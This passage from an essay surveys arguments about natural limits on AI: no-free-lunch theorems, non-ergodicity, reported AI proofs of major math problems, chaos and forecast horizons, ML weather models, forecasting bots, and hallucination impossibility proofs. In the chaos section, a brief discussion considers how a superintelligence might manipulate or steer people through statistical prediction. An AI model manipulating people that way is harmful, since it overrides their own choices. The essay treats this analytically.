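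Goldfeder and colleagues in fact cite a related theorem about optimization, the search for the best of many options. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which it holds. All search methods do equally well on a finite set of problems if and only if every problem is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among any problem's options always produces a problem that is also in the set. Igel and Toussaint say that practical classes of problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, a hiker searching for the lowest point in a valley can count on nearby spots having similar heights, and shuffling the heights would destroy that pattern.

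### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built a preference for simplicity into their 2007 definition of universal intelligence. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every computable environment. But they do not give each one the same weight. If *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for an environment *μ*, then the intelligence of an agent *π* is

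Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over all the environments and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in each, on a scale that ends at 1.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as unfeasible because strong ability on such a vast set of tasks would require infinite resources. The weights largely overcome this objection. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an agent could fail in all but a finite number of environments and still come close to the top score, though that number might be enormous. The definition is also hard to use because no program can calculate *K* in general, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that turning the definition into a test would raise practical problems.

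None of this proves that the world is simple. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that part of the no-free-lunch theorem still holds, because nobody can give an absolute justification for a learner's assumptions, including a preference for simplicity. Learning theory can show only that a method works well relative to certain assumptions. This is the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the 18th century. It affects people as much as machines, so it gives no reason to expect machines to fall below human ability.

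### Specialists and generalists

The practical case for specialization doesn't depend on the theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with limited energy will do better by using it on a few tasks than by spreading it over many. They cite AlphaFold, which was built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, and doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry could match it.

This argument assumes that what a system learns for one task is of little use for the others. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning one task can help with another when the two share structure, but say that tasks can interfere with each other when they don't. How much structure real tasks share is an empirical question. The history that Goldblum and colleagues trace favors general systems so far, since transformers have replaced separate methods for text, images and tables. Goldfeder and colleagues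 reply that some apparently general models succeed by sending different queries to different specialized parts. They may well be right, but this reply makes their claim hard to test, because even a general system that beat every specialist could always be described as internally specialized.

The paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. This standard is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence that machines will stay below human level has misread it.

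### The argument from non-ergodic processes

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that machines will stay below the human level, a view they have defended since a 2022 book. They claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, however fast computers become. They say human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. They define a complex system as one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed space of possible states. They argue that mathematics can describe such systems only partially and approximately, so computers, which can only run mathematical models, cannot reproduce what these systems do.

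The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one history for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible histories at once. A fair die is like this: one person rolling it a million times and a million people rolling it once will both average about 3.5. More exactly, let *T* be the rule that moves a system forward one step, and suppose that it leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged. The system is ergodic if every set of states that *T* neither leads into nor out of has a probability of either 0 or 1, so that the system doesn't divide into regions where a history could get stuck. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system, for almost every starting state *x* and any quantity *f* with a finite average,

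(1/*n*) Σ *f*(*Tᵏx*) → E[*f*] as *n* → ∞

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *n* − 1.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters, who has written on ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, which looks like growth of 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over time, the multiplier per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5% a round.

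If many players start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth should be about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with 52 cents. Only about one player in seven comes out ahead, and a few very lucky ones hold nearly all the money. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what would happen to any one player.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on a sample of cases. The usual guarantee that low error in training means low error in use requires both sets of cases to come from the same fixed distribution. If the process behind the data isn't ergodic, they argue, later cases will come from a different distribution and the guarantee no longer holds. They hold that human intelligence and its environment are always non-ergodic, so nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces and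 no model can learn it.

### From no guarantee to impossible

The paper's own example of a gamble counts against this argument. The gamble isn't ergodic, but a person who watched a few hundred rounds could work out the two multipliers and the odds of each, and then calculate the chance of any result at any later round. Wealth has no stable average over time, but the multipliers come from the same distribution in every round, which is what a learner needs to know. Non-ergodicity and a shifting distribution are different properties, and the paper infers the second from the first without showing that it follows.

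Landgrebe and Smith partly anticipate this. They say the simple example does not generalize, because real complex systems lack the recurring patterns that would make them regular. But then their argument depends on that lack of patterns, and they would have to show that human behavior has too few of them to learn from. They themselves accept that language models have learned to produce mostly correct syntax.

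A second gap is that a learner can still succeed without a guarantee of success. The forager had no guarantee about the three unknown mushrooms, but still did well if the rule about red caps held. To prove that a learner must fail on new cases, someone would have to show that the old cases contain no usable information about them. The no-free-lunch theorem relies on this assumption, which seems no more plausible for human life than for mushrooms.

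Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. They are materialists, so they take the brain to be purely physical. At least one kind of physical system, then, copes with a world whose future keeps departing from its past, after a finite evolutionary history and a finite childhood. On their view, no complete mathematical model of that world is possible, so the brain must cope without one. The lack of such a model therefore can't be what prevents machines from coping too.

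### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a computer can only run models, whereas a brain doesn't run a model at all. This answer relies on an ambiguity in the word "model". Every program is a piece of mathematics, but it need not be a mathematical description of a brain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov using the rules of chess, a way of scoring positions and a very fast search, with no description of his brain.

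They think general intelligence is different because it needs the whole human system to be working. As evidence, they point out that drugs or illnesses that disturb only part of the brain impair thinking. But a bird with a broken wing can't fly either, and airplanes still fly without flapping. The impairment shows that the brain depends on its parts, but not that anything else doing the same job would need the same parts.

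Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they respond to two arguments that general AI is possible. One appeals to a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded range of inputs. As they say, the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a finite amount of data would find it. The theorem also assumes that there is a fixed function to approximate.

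The other argument starts from the physicist David Deutsch's proposed principle that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would have to start from the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. This rules out exact brain simulation in practice, but developers of today's AI systems aren't trying to simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact copy of a brain would predict an open environment poorly. That is true, but the original brain, which they call intelligent, is no better at it.

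### Proofs that nobody had written

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with new material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) that were absent from their training data. Much of their paper argues that high benchmark scores are poor evidence against this prediction, because the test questions have often leaked into the training data. Unsolved mathematical problems avoid this difficulty, because no model can have memorized a proof that nobody has found.

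Their paper is dated October 9, 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had announced the fluid-flow proof that Mukunda mentions. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that they do. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

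About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof together. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, enough to fill roughly a million books. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

People contributed a good deal to the solution. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, assigned more agents to it when about 100 of them solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and passed the most useful findings from group to group. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their construction needed a badly behaved outside force, and the remaining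 hurdle was to make that force smooth. Scientific American adds that many experts had imagined the problem with no outside force, and that the method may not extend to that version. Still, the problem as officially written is solved, and the agents took a step that no human had published.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved six weeks after Landgrebe and Smith's paper. It states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros are the points where the function equals 0, and they are linked to the spacing of the prime numbers. In August, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, although the attempt raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anyone who took that failure for a limit was proved wrong within about three months. *Claude and Levent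 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how people checked it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions.

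It is harder to say how much of the proof was Claude's. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge began with a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me".

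Alpöge has also said that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* noted that there was still no conventional written explanation for other mathematicians to study. In Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find the proof. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist, could not tell in *Initial Thoughts on RH* how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in steering AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power.

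Regardless of how the credit is divided, Claude and OpenAI's agents had to produce long stretches of correct reasoning that did not appear in any training data. The prediction about unseen sequences has therefore failed, at least in mathematics. Even if the individual steps resembled familiar ones and only the combination was new, as is probably true of most human proofs, recombining familiar steps can solve problems that people had failed to solve for more than a century.

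These results do not refute the broader claim of impossibility, because mathematics has fixed rules and, as Karpathy noted, answers that a computer can check. Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", which explicit equations can capture, and they can consistently say that a proof is no evidence of how a machine would handle a long negotiation or a changing society. Yudkowsky also limits what he infers from the Riemann proof: he expects the methods to carry over to anything people can definitely test. Many human tasks have no such test, and machines' failures at them would be better evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's claim than their equations are.

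The proofs also bear on LeCun's side of the argument. Claude is a general-purpose language model, the kind of system that Goldfeder and colleagues consider a dead end, partly because they think its errors multiply as its output gets longer. They would have expected a system specialized in number theory to find the proofs first. But their view that human ability is not a natural limit looks more plausible now than when they wrote it.

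## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Even if human ability is not a natural limit, there may be natural limits above it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that some tasks have a limit no intelligence can pass, however much memory and computing power it has. They wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, to question Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that a great enough intelligence could work out the world's whole future from its present state.

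Heninger and Johnson discuss tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly, such as predicting chaotic systems far ahead. Other tasks are so easy that an AI could never do them much better than people do, such as playing tic-tac-toe.

### How long a forecast lasts

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially. If the uncertainty starts at δ₀, then after a time *t* it is roughly

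δ(*t*) = δ₀ e^(λ*t*)

where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast stops being useful when the uncertainty reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can accept. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Better measurement helps little because the horizon depends on the logarithm of δ₀. Making δ₀ a thousand times smaller adds ln(1000)/λ to the horizon, or about ten doubling times, however long the horizon was before. If errors double every day, instruments a thousand times better add about ten days, and the next ten days require another thousandfold improvement. Faster computers help only by reducing errors in the calculation itself.

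Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. Three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. A ball bounces among them on a flat table without friction. Suppose it approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance *b* from the center. It hits the surface at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ. Shifting the line sideways by a small amount d*b* changes θ by d*b*/(*R* cos θ), and the direction in which the ball bounces off changes by twice that. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the distance between the two possible paths is at least

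2*L* × d*b*/(*R* cos θ) ≥ (2*L*/*R*) d*b* = 5 d*b*

so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by five or more.

Heninger starts with an uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ meters, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces, it grows by a factor of 5¹², to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one possible path could hit the next disk in the middle while another missed it. Someone who knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimeter would lose track of it after three or four bounces. Making that measurement a million times more precise, to the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine bounces.

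Heninger says that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than this, but that limit is too strict. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits position and momentum jointly, and a heavy object can have a very small uncertainty in both position and speed. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at one meter per second, the principle allows a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ meters. The same formula then gives a limit of about 22 bounces, although heat and air currents would spoil the experiment well before that. The correction hardly affects the argument, because reducing Heninger's minimum uncertainty by a factor of about ten million adds only ten bounces.

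### Prediction and control

Good pinball players keep a ball in play far longer than this calculation might suggest. Heninger explains that they catch it on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. He sees this as evidence for the limit on prediction, because the players have to avoid what they can't predict. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually works this way, and that sensible people avoid situations where only a genius could succeed.

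One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay wrote that people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by being ready for whatever comes. Another argued that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer, because a tiny push now can have a large effect later.

Steering works on the pinball table when the player can keep correcting the ball's path. Suppose a player can measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimeter and nudge it after every bounce. The error grows to about half a millimeter by the next bounce, and the player then corrects it. The player could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely, even without being able to predict where it would be after five bounces without nudges. The 12-bounce ceiling applies only to a player who can't touch the ball after launching it. With repeated corrections, an agent can therefore control a system further ahead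 than it can predict it. One commenter claimed that no agent can do this, which is true for a single push.

Steering a chaotic system with repeated corrections requires constant contact with it and fast enough reactions, and nobody has anything like that for the atmosphere. Opponents can also make these corrections fail. One commenter pointed out that people who react faster than an AI could undo its pushes even if they were much less intelligent, and could make themselves harder to steer by basing some decisions on random numbers.

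Another reply was that people should ask a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on impossible forecasts. For example, a sea wall protects a city whenever the storm comes. But a city that knew the date a year ahead could evacuate for much less than the price of a wall. Where a robust plan exists, then, limits on prediction raise the cost of reaching a goal but don't make it impossible.

Several critics also thought the essay's title was true but beside the point. One imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at 100 times human speed. Such an AI wouldn't be omniscient, but it would be far more capable than any human organization. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* likewise accepts that chaos would limit what a superintelligence could do, but argues that this wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity. Heninger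 and Johnson accept that performance far above human level is possible on many tasks. The limit they describe doesn't conflict with Yudkowsky's efficiency argument either, since it applies to people too.

The more important disagreement is about predicting people. Heninger and Johnson suggest that if some human behavior is unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate us. The strong version of this premise is that nobody could reliably predict what a particular person will do in the long run, which AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls "clearly false". It is still an open question whether some aspects of behavior are inherently unpredictable. Single neurons and small networks of them can be chaotic, but it isn't clear how much this affects what a person decides.

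Manipulation rarely needs exact predictions. A swindler who writes to a million people only has to know roughly what share will answer, and Heninger and Johnson say that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not. One commenter was mildly reassured by the thought that if an AI had to keep correcting a person's behavior to control it, a nature retreat might be enough to end that control.

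Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos could make it much harder to copy a brain in software, because an accurate model of a chaotic neuron might have to include its proteins or even its atoms. A commenter objected that people reliably do very unlikely things, such as traveling to the Moon, and that there must be an understandable reason for this. The commenter argued that the exact course of a chaotic process can't be that reason, because a random number generator could supply any predictable benefit it has. This seems right about general intelligence, though a copy of a particular person's brain would still diverge from the original.

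### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-known chaotic system, and the usual estimate is that nobody can forecast it day by day more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

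In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a firmer limit than the horizon formula implies. Small eddies in the air change faster than large weather systems, so errors in them also grow faster, and then spread to larger scales. Better measurement confines the initial error to smaller and faster eddies, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first halving of the error added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, no amount of halving could add more than eight days. Under the horizon formula, every halving adds the same amount of time, so a forecaster with good enough instruments could in principle predict as far ahead as they liked.

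More recent estimates are slightly longer. Vonich and Hakim cite a study that found that cutting the errors in today's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other studies they cite, detailed simulations stayed partly predictable for about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

Vonich and Hakim tested whether the limit could be much longer, using Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast. GraphCast learned from decades of past weather to predict the next snapshot of the atmosphere from the current one, and it forecasts further ahead by using each prediction to make the next. Vonich and Hakim took a starting snapshot from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather, ran GraphCast forward and compared the result with the actual weather. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how each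 number in the starting snapshot affected the error, and they changed all the numbers slightly to reduce that error. They repeated this hundreds of times, matching two days of weather at first and then longer and longer periods.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. On the tenth day, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average, and even the least improved had 77% less. For 61 of the starting times, they matched as many as 32 days. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, by the common standard of a correlation of at least 0.6 between the forecast and actual departures from the seasonal average. They had some detectable skill until day 33.

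Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because making the adjustments required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim claim only that there are starting points from which a forecast can stay accurate for a month. Even this is uncertain, because an adjustment can improve a forecast by canceling out GraphCast's mistakes instead of correcting errors in the starting snapshot. When Vonich and Hakim ran another model, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted snapshots, its error on the fourth day fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of the gap arose because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted numbers.

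In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting snapshot alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal settings for each forecast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the snapshot, so a large improvement doesn't show whether the snapshot or the model was wrong. They then accepted changes to the snapshot only if those changes also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. GraphCast's error reduction from adjusting the snapshot alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. Some of the original improvement was probably real, but much of it was specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim are now less sure that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because it could partly reflect overfitting, where the adjustments fit the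 details of each case instead of correcting anything general.

### Weather models that miss the butterfly effect

The experiment also depends on whether machine-learning models are chaotic in the same way as the atmosphere. In physics-based simulations, the smallest errors grow fastest, as Lorenz expected. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that errors in machine-learning models instead grow exponentially at the same rate, however small they are at first. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer models that forecast a range of possible outcomes, and these also reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly.

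Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A model trained on these data can learn the average effect of small eddies on large weather systems without picking up the errors that grow in those eddies. The same team trained networks to run the weather backward, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing erase information about the past. One network still did so with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days forward. This suggests that such networks learn a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

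Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, which move forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. In the one-hour version, small errors grew almost as they do in a physics-based simulation, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. The comparison is flawed because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can add a new error at each one. A simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones provided clearer evidence. A network given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one given all the variables at the shortest interval. Without the fast variables, errors mostly grew slowly even at the shortest interval, so the number of steps can't fully explain the difference.

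Vonich and Hakim interpret the missing error growth differently. Their adjusted forecasts matched the real weather for weeks, so they suggest that small errors may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. That is possible, but someone who already knows the later weather can probably adjust a smooth model to match it for longer than any forecaster could. Better instruments would not provide that knowledge. The two-week limit may well be too low, since it began as an extrapolation from a crude model, but none of these experiments produced a real forecast beyond it.

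Recent gains in hurricane forecasting come from real forecasts, but over much shorter periods. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's hurricane model is on average as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead. Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, up to September 6 of the 2026 season, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. These gains don't test the two-week limit, because five days is well within it, but they do show that earlier forecasts were less accurate than they could have been.

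### Forecasting human affairs

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people implies a ceiling of another kind, set by chance. The forecasting website Metaculus has been testing this by giving AI systems, which it calls bots, the same questions as professional forecasters. A typical question is how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. For each question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

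score = 100 × ln(*p*_bots / *p*_pros)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots averaged −0.26 against ten professionals. This score is equivalent to the bots giving an outcome a probability of 49.9% when the professionals gave it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the average was −20.03, equivalent to the bots giving it 41%.

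Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that Metaculus picked the spring bot team by its results on questions the professionals did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus warns that the lack of a significant difference does not establish a tie. The bots averaged −1.25 over 99 questions that season, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. The summer difference was also far from significant (*p* = 0.935).

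A ceiling would produce equal scores, but so would bots that were still catching up. The earlier seasons show that a lack of progress can be misleading. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.03. They had almost closed the gap with humans by the following spring, though those four results might have suggested that they had reached their limit well below human level. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, judged that they were close. A bot was then leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

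Individual bots also seem to have room to improve. When Metaculus ranked bots and professionals individually in the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the spring, it ran eight models both normally and with more reasoning, and all eight scored better with more reasoning. (None of these bots was among the ten best, so the gain may not extend to the best bots.) Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that experts think AI is still worse than the best human forecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Since some people do better on those questions, randomness in the events can't be what limits the AI systems.

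Another benchmark, ForecastBench, provides somewhat better evidence of a ceiling. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. According to *The Copier Line*, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they saw, and 442 did worse. Nobody could beat the price if it already reflected everything anyone could know, but nobody would beat it by copying it either. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market's, and says that nobody has checked whether newer systems copy too. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest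 in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

Heninger could calculate a ceiling for pinball because the sizes of the disks and gaps determine how fast errors grow. Nobody has measured anything similar for elections or car sales, so a ceiling there is still a guess based on scores. Narayanan and Kapoor's guess fits the summer result, and further seasons will test it. A ceiling will become more likely if much better models keep scoring close to zero against the professionals. If the bots clearly beat the professionals, people were not as close to the limit as Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

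## Whether language models must hallucinate

Published proofs support the claim that language models will always hallucinate, unlike the claim that there is a ceiling on forecasting. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots declined to answer. Whether a model must make such errors depends mostly on whether it is allowed to decline.

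### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the best-known proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a function that takes any string of text and always returns an answer. A second function, *f*, gives the only correct answer to each question, and a model hallucinates if it ever differs from *f*. They ask whether any training procedure could produce a model that matches *f* on every question, whatever *f* is.

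They prove that none could, using a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put the models in a numbered list, and count each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. Number the questions as well. For yes-or-no questions, the list might start like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
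|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes | no |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Truth (*f*) | no | yes | no | yes |

Reversing each bold answer on the diagonal gives the last row, which is the truth. The truth therefore differs from model 1 on question 1, from model 2 on question 2, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. Model 4 gets the first three questions right but the fourth wrong, because the fourth entry in the last row is the reverse of its answer.

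A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. Suppose that the answers are numbers, and let the true answer to question *n* be one more than the largest answer that any of the first *n* models gives to it. Then model 4 is wrong on question 4 and on every question after it. Xu and colleagues also conclude that no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work, since a model that checks its work is also on the list of models.

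### What the proof assumes

The proof places no limits on what the truth can be, so it takes the models as given and then defines *f* to contradict them. Real facts, such as the capital of Australia, don't change according to what a chatbot says. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one, but the proof shows only that some possible truth would contradict each model, not that the actual truth does. A program could also get every question in the table right by running each model on its own question and reversing the answer. The theorem therefore closely resembles the weaker no-free-lunch result, in which every learner fails some task that another learner does perfectly.

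Later papers partly repair this by using questions whose correct answers are fixed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose a model always answered yes or no and was wrong about only finitely many programs. A table of the right answers for those programs, combined with the model for all the others, would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

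This is a better argument, because programmers do ask whether a loop will end. But no person has a general method for the halting problem either, so it doesn't reveal a weakness peculiar to language models. The same paper's diagonal proof of infinitely many errors contains a mistake. The index of the model contradicted on question *k* is the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1, which is always *k*, so each model is contradicted only once. The construction with the largest answer avoids this problem.

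Both arguments also require the model to answer. In the setup of Xu and colleagues, "I don't know" is just another string, and it counts as an error unless *f* contains it. They acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But once it answers any question outside its training data, they add, some possible truth makes the answer wrong, which is Hume's problem of induction again.

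Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not cover models that get information in other ways, such as from a database. Building on this exception, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* that a model can avoid hallucination by consulting an "oracle". However, their proof defines the truth as whatever the oracle returns, and the model simply repeats it. Web search is a much less reliable oracle, as measurements of models with search show.

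### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely make errors in use. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and question *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ. If a model answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others incorrectly, the chance that it gets any given query wrong is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

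Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that one training method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired, given enough training examples with correct answers. This holds whatever the correct answers are and however the questions are distributed. The deliberately crude method memorizes the answers to short questions and ignores long ones, which works because sufficiently long questions are rare.

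Suzuki and colleagues say that the amount of data needed can be huge, and that no method can do much better without assuming something about how language works. With only 26 letters and a space, there are already about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. So they have not shown that any developer could make hallucinations negligible this way, but they have shown that the diagonal argument can't explain why a chatbot invents a meaning for "PGGB". The cause must lie in the data or the training method, and developers can change both.

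### The price of never being wrong

A system can avoid every error by abstaining (declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"), but a system that always abstains is useless. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, therefore asks which questions a system can be guaranteed to answer if it must never be wrong.

One example is a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, which prove some sentences, refute others and leave the rest open. No program that always finishes can answer yes to every provable sentence and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the open ones.

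The reason is that arithmetic can describe programs by giving them code numbers, and one of its sentences amounts to "this program does not answer yes to this sentence". If the program answers yes, the sentence is false, and tracing the program's steps gives a refutation from the axioms. If it answers no, the sentence is true and provable from the axioms. Either answer is therefore an error. The program can avoid the error by abstaining, but the sentence is then also true and provable, so the program has failed to answer a question that the axioms settle.

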